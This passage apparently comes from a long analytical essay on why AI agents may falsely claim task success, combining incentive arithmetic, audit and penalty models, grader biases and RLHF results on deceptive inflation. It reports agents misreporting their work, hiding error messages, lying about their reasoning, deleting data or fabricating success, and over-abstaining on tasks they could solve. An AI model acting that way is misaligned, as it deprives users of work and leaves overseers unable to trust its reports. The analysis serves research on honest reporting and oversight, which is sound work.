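A claim of success is evidence of success in the model only because some agents admit failure. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. They showed that such messages can convey less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, and none once they diverge far enough.

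An agent that earns reward for looking successful has a reason to claim success whether or not it succeeded. If every agent does so, q is zero and the last factor in the odds is 1, so a rational grader would ignore the claim and leave the estimate at 0.625. On this view, overclaiming becomes less effective as it becomes more common.

Even if a grader ignored every claim of success, it could still believe an admission of failure, since a successful agent has no reason to make one. In *AgentSWE*, for example, the records contradicted none of the admissions. A failed agent could therefore still be better off claiming success than admitting failure.

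The objection also requires the grader to have an accurate value of q for the agent it is grading, and many graders don't. A reward model learns from ratings of earlier outputs, and it may stay the same while training changes the agent. Suppose agents disclosed half their failures when the reward model was trained, so it learned to double the odds of success whenever an agent claimed success. If later training leads the agent to disclose no failures, the reward model with the weak check would still score claims as if 77% were true, when only 62.5% were.

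*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that correcting a grader's scores with error rates measured on an older agent can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. Three AI judges assessed patches, or proposed code changes, by 35 coding agents on 250 software issues. They accepted failed patches more often when a stronger agent had written them, even on the same issues. When Li corrected the judges' scores for each new version of an agent with the error rates from the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges saw only the patches in this part of the study, so the result concerns recalibration in general, not reports.

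People who review many agents' work face a similar problem. In *Multi-step SWE*, the two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. If agents claimed success on all other steps, a claim from the most forthcoming model would roughly triple the odds that the step had succeeded, while a claim from any non-Claude model would multiply them by at most 1.6. A hurried reviewer who gives all these reports equal weight will trust some too little and others too much.

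Experience with easy tasks can mislead reviewers too. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs, most set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. A reviewer could reasonably learn to trust such an agent on small tasks, but would learn little about how it reports on a week-long project.

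The cheap-talk objection holds only if the grader knows what share of its failures the agent currently admits on that kind of task, updates that figure as fast as training changes it, and lets it affect the score. Estimating the share requires full checks to find the failures. If 40% of attempts fail, 100 full checks find about 40 failures. If the agent admitted half of those, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 35% to 65%, so a claim of success might justify multiplying the odds of actual success by anything from 1.5 to 2.9. A company could pay for such audits regularly, and a developer who has caught the same agent overclaiming several times may make the adjustment informally. But audits cost the most on tasks that are hard to check, which is also where the grader most needs them.

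### Credit for sounding sure

Graders may also reward confident wording without estimating anything. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with human raters. The researchers told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Because the instructions might have changed the true number of errors, the researchers also annotated a sample of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall scores given by a separate group of raters, although good answers may sound more assertive.

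In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues examined which errors lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors mattered much less. Raters can see a refusal at a glance but have to work to find a factual error, so their scores followed what they could easily see. The texts were short summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models that are now long out of date. The tendency seems to be broader, though. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on confident output in several languages.

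Reward models have a similar bias toward confident answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without that phrase than with it, the opposite of what an ideal reward model would do. When the phrase was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reward models give an identical answer a higher score when it ends with a higher stated confidence.

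Developers can reduce this bias if they look for it. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. The models then tended to prefer confident wording on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged wording where they could not. A grader that behaved like this would be much closer to the rational grader that the cheap-talk objection assumes. However, the experiments used quiz questions and school mathematics, and a reward model has far less information for checking an agent's report on days of work.

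An agent's account of its own work can also sway AI judges, though the evidence is mixed. Advani found that judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign that the agent had completed the task, whether or not it had. But deleting the closing message improved their verdicts only slightly, so confident wording doesn't fully explain their errors.

Li tested the effect directly on 2,100 combinations of agent and software issue and did not find it. Three AI judges assessed each patch without a message, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the judges' acceptance rates for failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, all small enough to be chance.

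The judges ignored the messages even though they were poor at spotting bad patches. In Li's main study, where they saw no messages, they accepted between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed patches. A grader whose own check is weak therefore doesn't necessarily rely on the report. If nearly all the messages claimed success, ignoring them was the right response, as the cheap-talk argument predicts. A patch is also short enough for a judge to read in full, unlike the sources behind a long market analysis.

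Another result suggests that ease of checking does matter. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges tools to inspect the finished work, along with a note that attributed the wrong verdict to an expert reviewer. The note offered no evidence, but on every set of tasks it led the judges to reverse some verdicts they got right without it. When the two strongest judges did this, they had usually already found the decisive evidence themselves. Judges generally kept their correct verdicts more often on tasks with runnable tests than on tasks that seemed harder to verify, although the study did not measure verifiability directly. Judges may give less weight to an agent's claims about its own work than to a note from a supposed expert reviewer.

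### Reading the transcript instead

If a grader can easily inspect the transcript and the final state of the files, d is high and the report adds little.

This objection is strong where the transcript can settle the claim. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that compares reports with the records behind them. In a sample of ordinary coding reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while a model simply asked to find them caught 60%. Such software can read far more than a person would. But many graders, including most users, still start from the report, which includes only a small part of the record.

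*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report. The study used 5,851 coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers had recorded while working in their own repositories. A language model split each session's final message into separate claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to an action in the session's log, and an AI model handled the claims that the rules could not match. In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

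Much of this gap arises because reports are far shorter than sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, while the median report contained four claims. Because the method matched each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. A useful summary also leaves out most of the files the agent opened. The low coverage means that the report cannot replace the transcript, but it isn't evidence that agents were hiding anything.

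More worryingly, readers could not use a thin report as a warning sign. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions when the developer later changed or removed its code. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

The researchers also tried to measure how many claims the logs supported, but the measure failed its validation check. They coded 99 claims by hand and compared the results with an AI model's labels. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, while the researchers coded only 36% as supported. The two agreed on 56% of claims, not much better than chance. One claim the researchers coded as unsupported was "All tests pass", from a session where the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

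Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from their estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The one-in-eleven figure is safer, because a lenient model would match too many claims to actions and make the reports look more complete than they were. The failed check is also modest evidence about graders. Given candidate actions from the log, the AI model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected only seven that the hand coding accepted.

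Reading the log takes much longer than reading the report. If each action and its result took 30 seconds to read, the median session would take half an hour, while its four claims might take less than a minute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb. They also cite user studies in which people found basic action logs cumbersome to check, and a special interface for finding errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Reports save the most reading on long runs, but they may also be least reliable there. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that reports written by language models became less faithful as the number of steps grew.

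Some evidence never reaches the person who reads the log. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained. An AI reader answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports, 73.6% from everything shown in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record, which included the agents' reasoning. In one case, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error when the user next opened the site on another device, but it never conveyed this in its progress reports.

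When the researchers asked the agents the questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% of them correctly. A grader could therefore learn much more by asking the agent, but has to suspect a problem before knowing what to ask.

A grader who inspects only the final state can miss what happened on the way there. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs and found that in some of those scored as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or fabricated its success. A grader with access to the whole run can still miss such problems. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI judges on long computer tasks, warns that a judge may see that the requested output exists and overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable.

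The transcript can also contain evidence that the agent produced itself. *Multi-step SWE* points out that an agent writes tests according to its own reading of the instructions, so if it has misread them, the tests check for the wrong behavior. A grader who then finds a genuine record of every test passing has confirmed the agent's claim about its actions, but has learned little about whether the program does what the user wanted.

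A grader has even less evidence for judging a market analysis, because neither the transcript nor the finished document shows whether its forecasts are sensible. A grader with the right expertise can form an independent view, but one without it has little to rely on besides the agent's assurance that the analysis is sound.

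## When a false claim of success pays

An agent can mislead a grader that relies on its report, but it has an incentive to do so only if a false claim earns more than the truth. According to the third premise, the harder the work is to check, the more a false claim earns relative to an admission of failure.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it admits this, it receives the *admission reward*, r. If it claims success, it receives R when the grader believes the claim and loses L when the grader catches it. With a catch rate of d, the claim earns on average

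(1 − d)R − dL.

The claim pays when this is more than r, which rearranges to

d < (R − r)/(R + L).

Let R = 1 and r = 0.2. If the agent gets neither a reward nor a penalty when the grader catches a false claim (L = 0), it does better on average by making one whenever the catch rate is below 0.8. A penalty as large as the reward (L = 1) lowers that threshold to 0.4.

The false claim's advantage over an admission is (R − r) − d(R + L). With L = 1, every ten-point drop in the catch rate adds 0.2 to that advantage. The third premise is therefore true as long as R, r and L stay the same. But developers choose those values, and the premise would fail if they could make up for a weak check by raising the penalty for false claims or the reward for admissions.

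The agent doesn't have to do this calculation. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the economics of law enforcement to AI training in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They call an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. In that sense, the inequality compares the average scores that training gives to two kinds of report.

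In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Likewise, an agent could learn to overclaim success without any special disposition to deceive.

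### Grading without penalties or without checks

Many grading schemes give 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so r and L are both zero. The threshold is then 1, and a false claim raises the expected score if it has any chance of being accepted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved the equivalent result for exam questions. Under such scoring, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that response, including SWE-bench, which tests software patches.

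"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. With r = 0, the inequality above then gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%.

The proposal depends on a grader who knows the right answers, as in an exam where only the model is unsure. On a long agent task, the agent may know that it failed when the grader does not. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, answering is normally worthwhile from 90% confidence, but if the grader caught only half of the wrong answers, that threshold would fall to 80%.

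Penalties for false claims have no effect if nobody checks the claims. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a firm that alone knows what its project earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment to the investor cannot depend on earnings, because the firm would always report whatever let it pay least. The firm therefore pays a fixed amount unless it reports that it did badly, which triggers an audit. An agent gains by overstating its results instead, so its claims of success are the reports that need auditing.

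Su (2026) reaches the same result for AI assistants in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. In Su's model, an agent whose work nobody verifies always reports success if there is any bonus for doing so. Su also simulated an assistant working through thousands of tasks. When it received a bonus of half the task's value for each claimed success, without verification, the true success rate stayed at about 54%, but the work went from a net gain of 5,269 units to a net loss of 3,166 after payments.

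Su concludes that such a bonus "buys claims, not work", but the simulation is weaker evidence that the bonus causes false claims. A third of the claims were false with or without the bonus, because Su's rules made the agent's tendency to overclaim depend on verification, not on the bonus.

### Longer tasks need larger penalties

Suppose an agent's run has T steps, and in one of them it made up a result that its final report relies on. A grader reads 20 steps chosen at random and recognises the false one if it comes up, so d = 20/T. The smallest penalty that removes the incentive is

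L = (R − r)/d − R.

As run length increases from 40 to 400 steps, the catch rate falls from 50% to 5% and the penalty rises from 0.6 to 15.

A penalty that large also affects honest agents. If the false-alarm rate is f, an agent that truthfully reports success loses f(R + L) on average. The table uses f = 2%, with R = 1 and r = 0.2 as before.

| Steps in the run | Catch rate | Penalty needed | Average loss to an honest success | What an honest success still earns |
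|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.968 |
| 400 | 5% | 15 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 39 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At 1,000 steps, a successful agent earns no more by reporting success than by reporting failure, and on longer runs it would earn more by reporting failure. In general, under the smallest penalty that deters false claims, an agent that truthfully reports success loses (f/d)(R − r) in expected reward. Penalties can therefore deter false claims without also deterring true ones only if the grader rejects false claims more often than true ones.

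The grader could instead read more, but would have to read 200 steps of a 400-step run to keep the catch rate at 50%. At two minutes a step, that takes nearly seven hours, compared with 40 minutes for the 40-step run.

A single false step is hard for a grader to catch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes spot checks on whether people understand AI-produced research, and calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of cases are failures. The same arithmetic applies to checking steps in a run where a quarter are false, whether the run has 400 steps or 4,000. A longer run therefore helps an agent hide one fabricated crucial number much more than it helps an agent hide shortcuts taken throughout.

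When failures are rare, *Comprehension Audits* recommends looking for warning signs. If these signs narrowed a 400-step run to 80 suspicious steps, including the false one, reading 20 of those 80 would raise the catch rate to 25% and lower the necessary penalty from 15 to 2.2.

### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Becker noticed that heavy punishment can substitute for detection. If offenders care only about average outcomes, a society can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and deter just as much crime with fewer police. He suggests this is one reason English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but convicted few offenders. Training that maximises average reward treats risk the same way, so in principle it could discourage false claims of success with very rare checks and heavy enough penalties.

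Townsend showed that auditing at random can be better than always auditing. Suppose an investor audits every firm that reports poor earnings. A successful firm would then lose by pretending to have done badly, so the investor can skip a few audits without tempting the firm to lie. If punishments could be unlimited, the investor could skip almost all the audits. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) mentions the same trade-off for work given to language models. Checking only some of the work saves money, but an agent that expects few checks may take advantage.

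Townsend's audits never make mistakes, so extreme punishments never fall on honest firms, but they can fall on honest agents if the grader raises false alarms. The grader can reduce this risk by reading every step of one run in twenty instead of 20 steps of every 400-step run. The amount of reading and the catch rate stay the same, but if 2% of the full audits produce a false alarm, the rate across all runs is only 0.1%. With a penalty of 15, an honest success then loses 0.016 on average instead of 0.32.

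Some training methods make large penalties for false claims less effective. They subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose an agent fails a task eight times, claims success seven times and admits failure once. With a catch rate of 5%, there is a 70% chance that the grader catches none of the seven claims. The admission then has the lowest score in the group, and its adjusted score is −2.6. If the grader catches one claim, the admission's adjusted score is no more than about +0.4, even with a penalty of 1,000, because a larger penalty also spreads the scores out more. On average, training would make admissions rarer whatever the size of the penalty. A method that skips the division would not have this problem, although very rare, very large penalties would still make its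 updates erratic.

Large penalties can also discourage an agent from trying when it isn't sure it will succeed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model initially got 70% of the problems right, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter higher, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose fast enough during training to keep answering worthwhile. When the penalty was four times the break-even value, the model abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

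Heavier penalties may lead to less checking. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor responds to rewards, as the agent does. Suppose the auditor gains 1 for each bad answer it catches and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than 10% of answers are bad. If the developer doubles what an agent loses when caught, half as many audits are enough to deter it, so the auditor cuts back until the agent is again indifferent between giving good and bad answers. At that point, 10% of answers are still bad. Economists call this the "paradox of penalties".

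Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people did inspect less when punishments were higher, but potential offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A developer can avoid the paradox in training by fixing the audit rate in advance. It is harder to avoid in a company where busy reviewers choose what to check and haven't found a false report for months.

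### Claiming success without doing the work

An agent can also skip the work and claim success anyway. Suppose doing the work costs 0.1, perhaps because the developer deducts reward for long runs, and succeeds half the time. With r = 0.2, an agent that does the work and reports the result honestly earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

An empty claim with no penalty earns 1 − d. It therefore beats honest work whenever the catch rate is below 0.5.

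But the agent could also do the work and claim success whatever the result, which earns 0.9 − 0.5d. This beats honest reporting when d is below 0.8, and beats an empty claim when d is above 0.2. So if checking becomes harder and the catch rate d falls, the agent's best strategy shifts from honest reporting to doing the work but lying about failures, and then to claiming success without doing the work. A penalty of 1 halves both thresholds, to 0.4 and 0.1.

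These figures assume that the grader catches both kinds of false claim equally often. An empty claim should be easier to catch than one backed by partial effort, because the transcript contains none of the claimed work. If an agent reads ten sources carefully and skims thirty, the transcript still shows that it opened all forty.

The amount of reward the agent loses by doing the work also matters. With R = 1, no penalty and a 50% chance of success, the lower threshold is twice that amount. If training deducts nothing for effort, the agent gains nothing by skipping the work, because trying can only improve its chances, but it would still gain by lying about failures.

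### When the score is the grader's estimate

The agent's reward may be the grader's estimated probability that it succeeded, rather than a fixed amount. In the earlier example, agents succeeded on 60% of tasks and admitted half their failures.

A failed agent that claims success gets nothing if the check catches it, and otherwise receives the grader's estimate of the probability that it succeeded. With a catch rate of 0.95, its expected reward is 0.05 × 0.984, or about 0.05. With a catch rate of 0.10, its expected reward is 0.90 × 0.769, or about 0.69. An agent that admits failure receives 0 either way, because the grader then knows that it failed.

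Discounting the claims doesn't remove this incentive. If the grader ignores them and uses only its own weak check, its estimate for work that passes is 0.625. A failed agent that claims success still expects 0.90 × 0.625, or about 0.56, because the grader can't tell failed work that passes the check from successful work. The agent's best option is to keep quiet about the failure, which it can do by claiming success.

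A false claim of success earns more reward when other agents are honest. If agents admitted every failure, a grader that accounted for this would give every claim of success full marks, and an occasional false claim would earn 0.90 on average with the weak check. To keep all agents honest, the reward for admitting failure would have to be at least 0.90 with the weak check, but only 0.05 with the strong one.

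Suppose the developer sets the admission reward at 0.7 and uses the weak check. A false claim earns more than 0.7 if agents admit more than about 52% of their failures, and less than 0.7 if they admit fewer. If the grader keeps its estimates up to date, training should push the admission rate towards 52% from either direction. Almost half of all failures would then stay hidden, even with a fairly generous admission reward.

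### The limits of rewarding admissions

An admission reward that is too high gives the agent a reason not to try. An agent that gives up immediately and says so receives r. If the work costs e and succeeds with probability p, doing it honestly is better only when

r < R − e/p.

If effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and the chance of success is 50%, the admission reward r must stay below 0.8. On a harder task with a 15% chance, it must stay below about 0.33. If every task has the same admission reward, agents will therefore give up on the hardest ones first.

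The reward must also be high enough to make lying unattractive, which requires r > R − d(R + L). When the check is weak, the reward and penalty have to be matched carefully. At a catch rate of 0.10 with no penalty, the reward would have to be above 0.9 to prevent false claims on the easier task and below 0.8 to keep the agent working, which is impossible. With a penalty of 2, any reward between 0.7 and 0.8 meets both conditions.

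In experiments, models often abstain much more than these break-even calculations suggest. Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model that received 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. It should have abstained only when its chance of success was below 10%. Instead, it abstained on 97.5% of the validation tasks and solved 1.5%. On a separate test, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

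*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a similar jump. Each model in the study received +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward for abstaining that varied between models. At −1, where abstaining was no better than being wrong, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, abstaining had the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right was below 5%, yet the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly. Raising the abstention reward further made little difference.

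A model that has begun to abstain on everything can get stuck, because all its responses get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its analysis of this kind of collapse as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

In quiz-like tasks, developers can counteract excessive caution by penalizing a model for declining questions it could have answered. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that a model became much too cautious without this penalty, and that adding it restored much of the model's accuracy. But developers need to know which questions are answerable, and on hard-to-check work they may not know whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

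Agarwal and colleagues had some success with rewards that changed during training. They trained a programmer and an auditor together, and periodically switched between eight sets of rewards according to how well the pair was doing. The programmer's incorrect solutions fell from 62% of all attempts and abstentions to 29%, while runs with fixed rewards stayed near 60%. On new problems, the programmer again submitted fewer wrong programs than a model trained with simple fixed rewards, but it abstained so often that it also solved fewer problems overall. The study used one training run per method, and its tasks came with tests that allowed accurate scoring.

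In most of these experiments, the model can either answer a short question or say nothing. An agent on a long task can admit failure and still deliver useful partial work, so a grader could make r depend on what the agent delivered. That would reduce the incentive to give up immediately, but someone would have to judge the value of the partial work.

Experiments that state the scoring rule in the prompt suggest that r may affect models' behaviour more than L does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one in which the reward for abstaining influenced models' decisions to answer far more than the penalty for errors did. It also cites work in which models refused more as penalties rose, but still departed from the choices that would have maximised their scores. The break-even formulas therefore show the direction of an incentive better than they predict how often a given model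 will lie.

### Combining checks and remembering past claims

A false claim doesn't pay if checking is good enough. For a machine-checked proof, the catch rate is close to 1, and even a tiny admission reward makes honesty the better choice. On other tasks, a grader may be able to combine several weak checks. If they fail independently, Su's formula for the combined catch rate is

d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ).

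Five independent checks that each catch 30% of false claims together catch 83%, which exceeds the 80% threshold that applies when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 40%, so two such checks are enough because together they catch 51%. But independence is a strong assumption, since five AI reviewers that overlook the same flaw are no better than one. Each extra check can also add false alarms.

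Repeated dealings can also deter false claims. Suppose a trusted agent earns an extra 0.1 on each of its next 50 jobs, but loses all of this if the customer catches it lying. The loss adds 5 to the penalty. With r = 0.2 and no other penalty, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.8/6, or about 0.13, so the customer could deter false claims by catching one in seven.

Su makes a related argument about effort, using a model in which a long relationship can substitute for close monitoring because an agent that does poor work risks losing later bonuses. The theory predicts that continuity should matter most when verification is weak, but Su's simulation did not confirm this. Giving the agent more to gain from a continuing relationship raised its effort by 2.2% when verification was weak and by 4.8% when it was stronger. Su attributes this result to settings in which the immediate bonus was already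 enough to motivate the agent, but did not run the test that would have shown whether this explanation is right.

The contract in that model also ends the bonuses after any verified failure, whether or not the agent admitted it. A record of honesty has value only if the customer treats an agent that admitted failing differently from one that concealed it. Otherwise, the risk of losing future work gives the agent another reason to hide its failures.

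It is also unclear how the prospect of future work would influence today's agents. Training usually scores each run separately, so losing a customer next month doesn't change the reward for a false claim today. Describing the stakes in the prompt may not help much. In 240 runs with two real models, Su found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on whether the models completed their tasks, though the experiment did not measure honesty.

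Reputation may work better through the companies that develop agents. Customers can stop buying an agent whose reports prove unreliable, which gives its developer a reason to spend more on audits or to reward admissions of failure in training. This could help when the quality of work becomes clear only later. If a market forecast proves wrong after a year, it is too late to change the agent's original score, but the customer can still consider the error when deciding whether to renew the contract.

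## How training can turn the payoff into a habit

Even when a false claim of success would raise an agent's score, the agent may not learn to make one. Training reinforces only behaviour that the agent has tried and that changes its score. To become a habit, the behaviour must also carry over to the tasks people give the agent later.

### From one score to one sentence

Suppose an agent has to review 40 files for bugs and reads only 30. It ends its report with either "I reviewed all 40 files" or "I reviewed 30 of the 40 files". The grader checks the bugs the agent reports but doesn't look at the tool calls. Reports with the false sentence seem more thorough, so they score 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for reports with the true one.

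Let s be the probability that the agent writes the false sentence after an incomplete review. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, which strengthens each output in proportion to its score, the log-odds of the false sentence change on average by

η × s(1 − s) × (0.6 − 0.5)

per update, where η is the step size. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the agent writes both versions equally often, because training then has the most opportunity to compare them. With η = 1, s rises from 10% to 90% in about 270 updates. Starting from 1%, it takes about 1,200. Starting from zero, it never rises. If the false sentence added only 0.01 to the score, the rise would take ten times as long but would end in the same place.

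The update is the same whether the agent lied, lost count or used a stock phrase, because the calculation doesn't depend on why it wrote the sentence.

Training makes a false statement more common only if the statement raises the score at least slightly, as it does when raters or reward models give higher scores to confident wording. If the statement has no effect on the score, then for work of the same quality it appears as often in low-scoring runs as in high-scoring ones. The updates that strengthen it and those that weaken it then cancel out over time, so a lack of checking isn't enough to make it more common.

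Halstead and Westover describe a case in which a reward model would have such a preference. A user asks a model to reason through a particular procedure, and the reward model receives the answer but not the reasoning. All else being equal, it would rate an output highest if the model falsely claimed to have followed the procedure. The claim helps only if the answer matches what the procedure would have produced, since a confident wrong answer may score worse than a hesitant one. In their example, about code for finding prime factors, OpenAI's o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when a comment in the code revealed that the number was prime, which gave the model the right answer without trying all the factors.

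Direct evidence also shows that scoring the outcome shapes the steps before it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgement of a piece of work, and the models also became better at finding the first error in it. On records of agents' work, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two reasoning models and by 2.5 points for a third model. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, where judging the answer usually means checking every step. Agents often fail because they leave something out or gather too little evidence, so no single step is clearly wrong. On such tasks, scoring the outcome also does less to correct a careless step.

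### When the evaluator sees only part of the run

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of runs, train a reward model on their choices, and train the agent to score well with that reward model. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed the more realistic case of *partial observability*, in which the agent has access to the full state of its environment but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log.

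Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B about which runs could have produced that view, and values the run at

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

the average value of the runs that might lie behind the log. The evaluator usually chooses the run with the higher G_obs. Given enough choices, and if each run always produces the same log, the reward model recovers G_obs up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the agent's runs, when it should maximise J, the average of G. The agent learns to produce runs that look good to the evaluator.

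In the paper's simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes concealment. Suppose r = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

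With normal logging, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. With error messages discarded, the attempt is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the evaluator overvalues it. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, so the evaluator can't tell whether CUDA failed or the agent never tried to install it. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, it values the outcome at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. It therefore values hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for normal logging, so training selects hiding errors.

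If p_hide is the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, silence looks worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r). This beats a visible failure whenever

p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training favoured normal logging.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's work looks better to the evaluator than the work of the best policy, or way of choosing actions, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work than the best policy but the evaluator underestimates it by less. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates its value as 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4.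 An openly logged attempt to install CUDA is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the evaluator estimates this correctly, so training selects it. A more suspicious evaluator can therefore stop the agent from hiding errors and still end up with worse work.

The paper proves that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, RLHF must produce at least one of these failures. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates an agent's runs, and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

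J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is called deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is called overjustification.

In simulations of the CUDA example, agents switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. Lang and colleagues then corrected the reward model for what the evaluator could see. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the evaluator's choices could not reveal the value of each kind of success.

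The evaluators in these simulations were formulas, and the agents could hide evidence but could not make statements to them, so the example is closest to silent omission. The same proof also applies to false statements if the final report counts as part of what the evaluator sees. The mismatch disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

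### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because the human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

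The evaluators then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from before training and which from after. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
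|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
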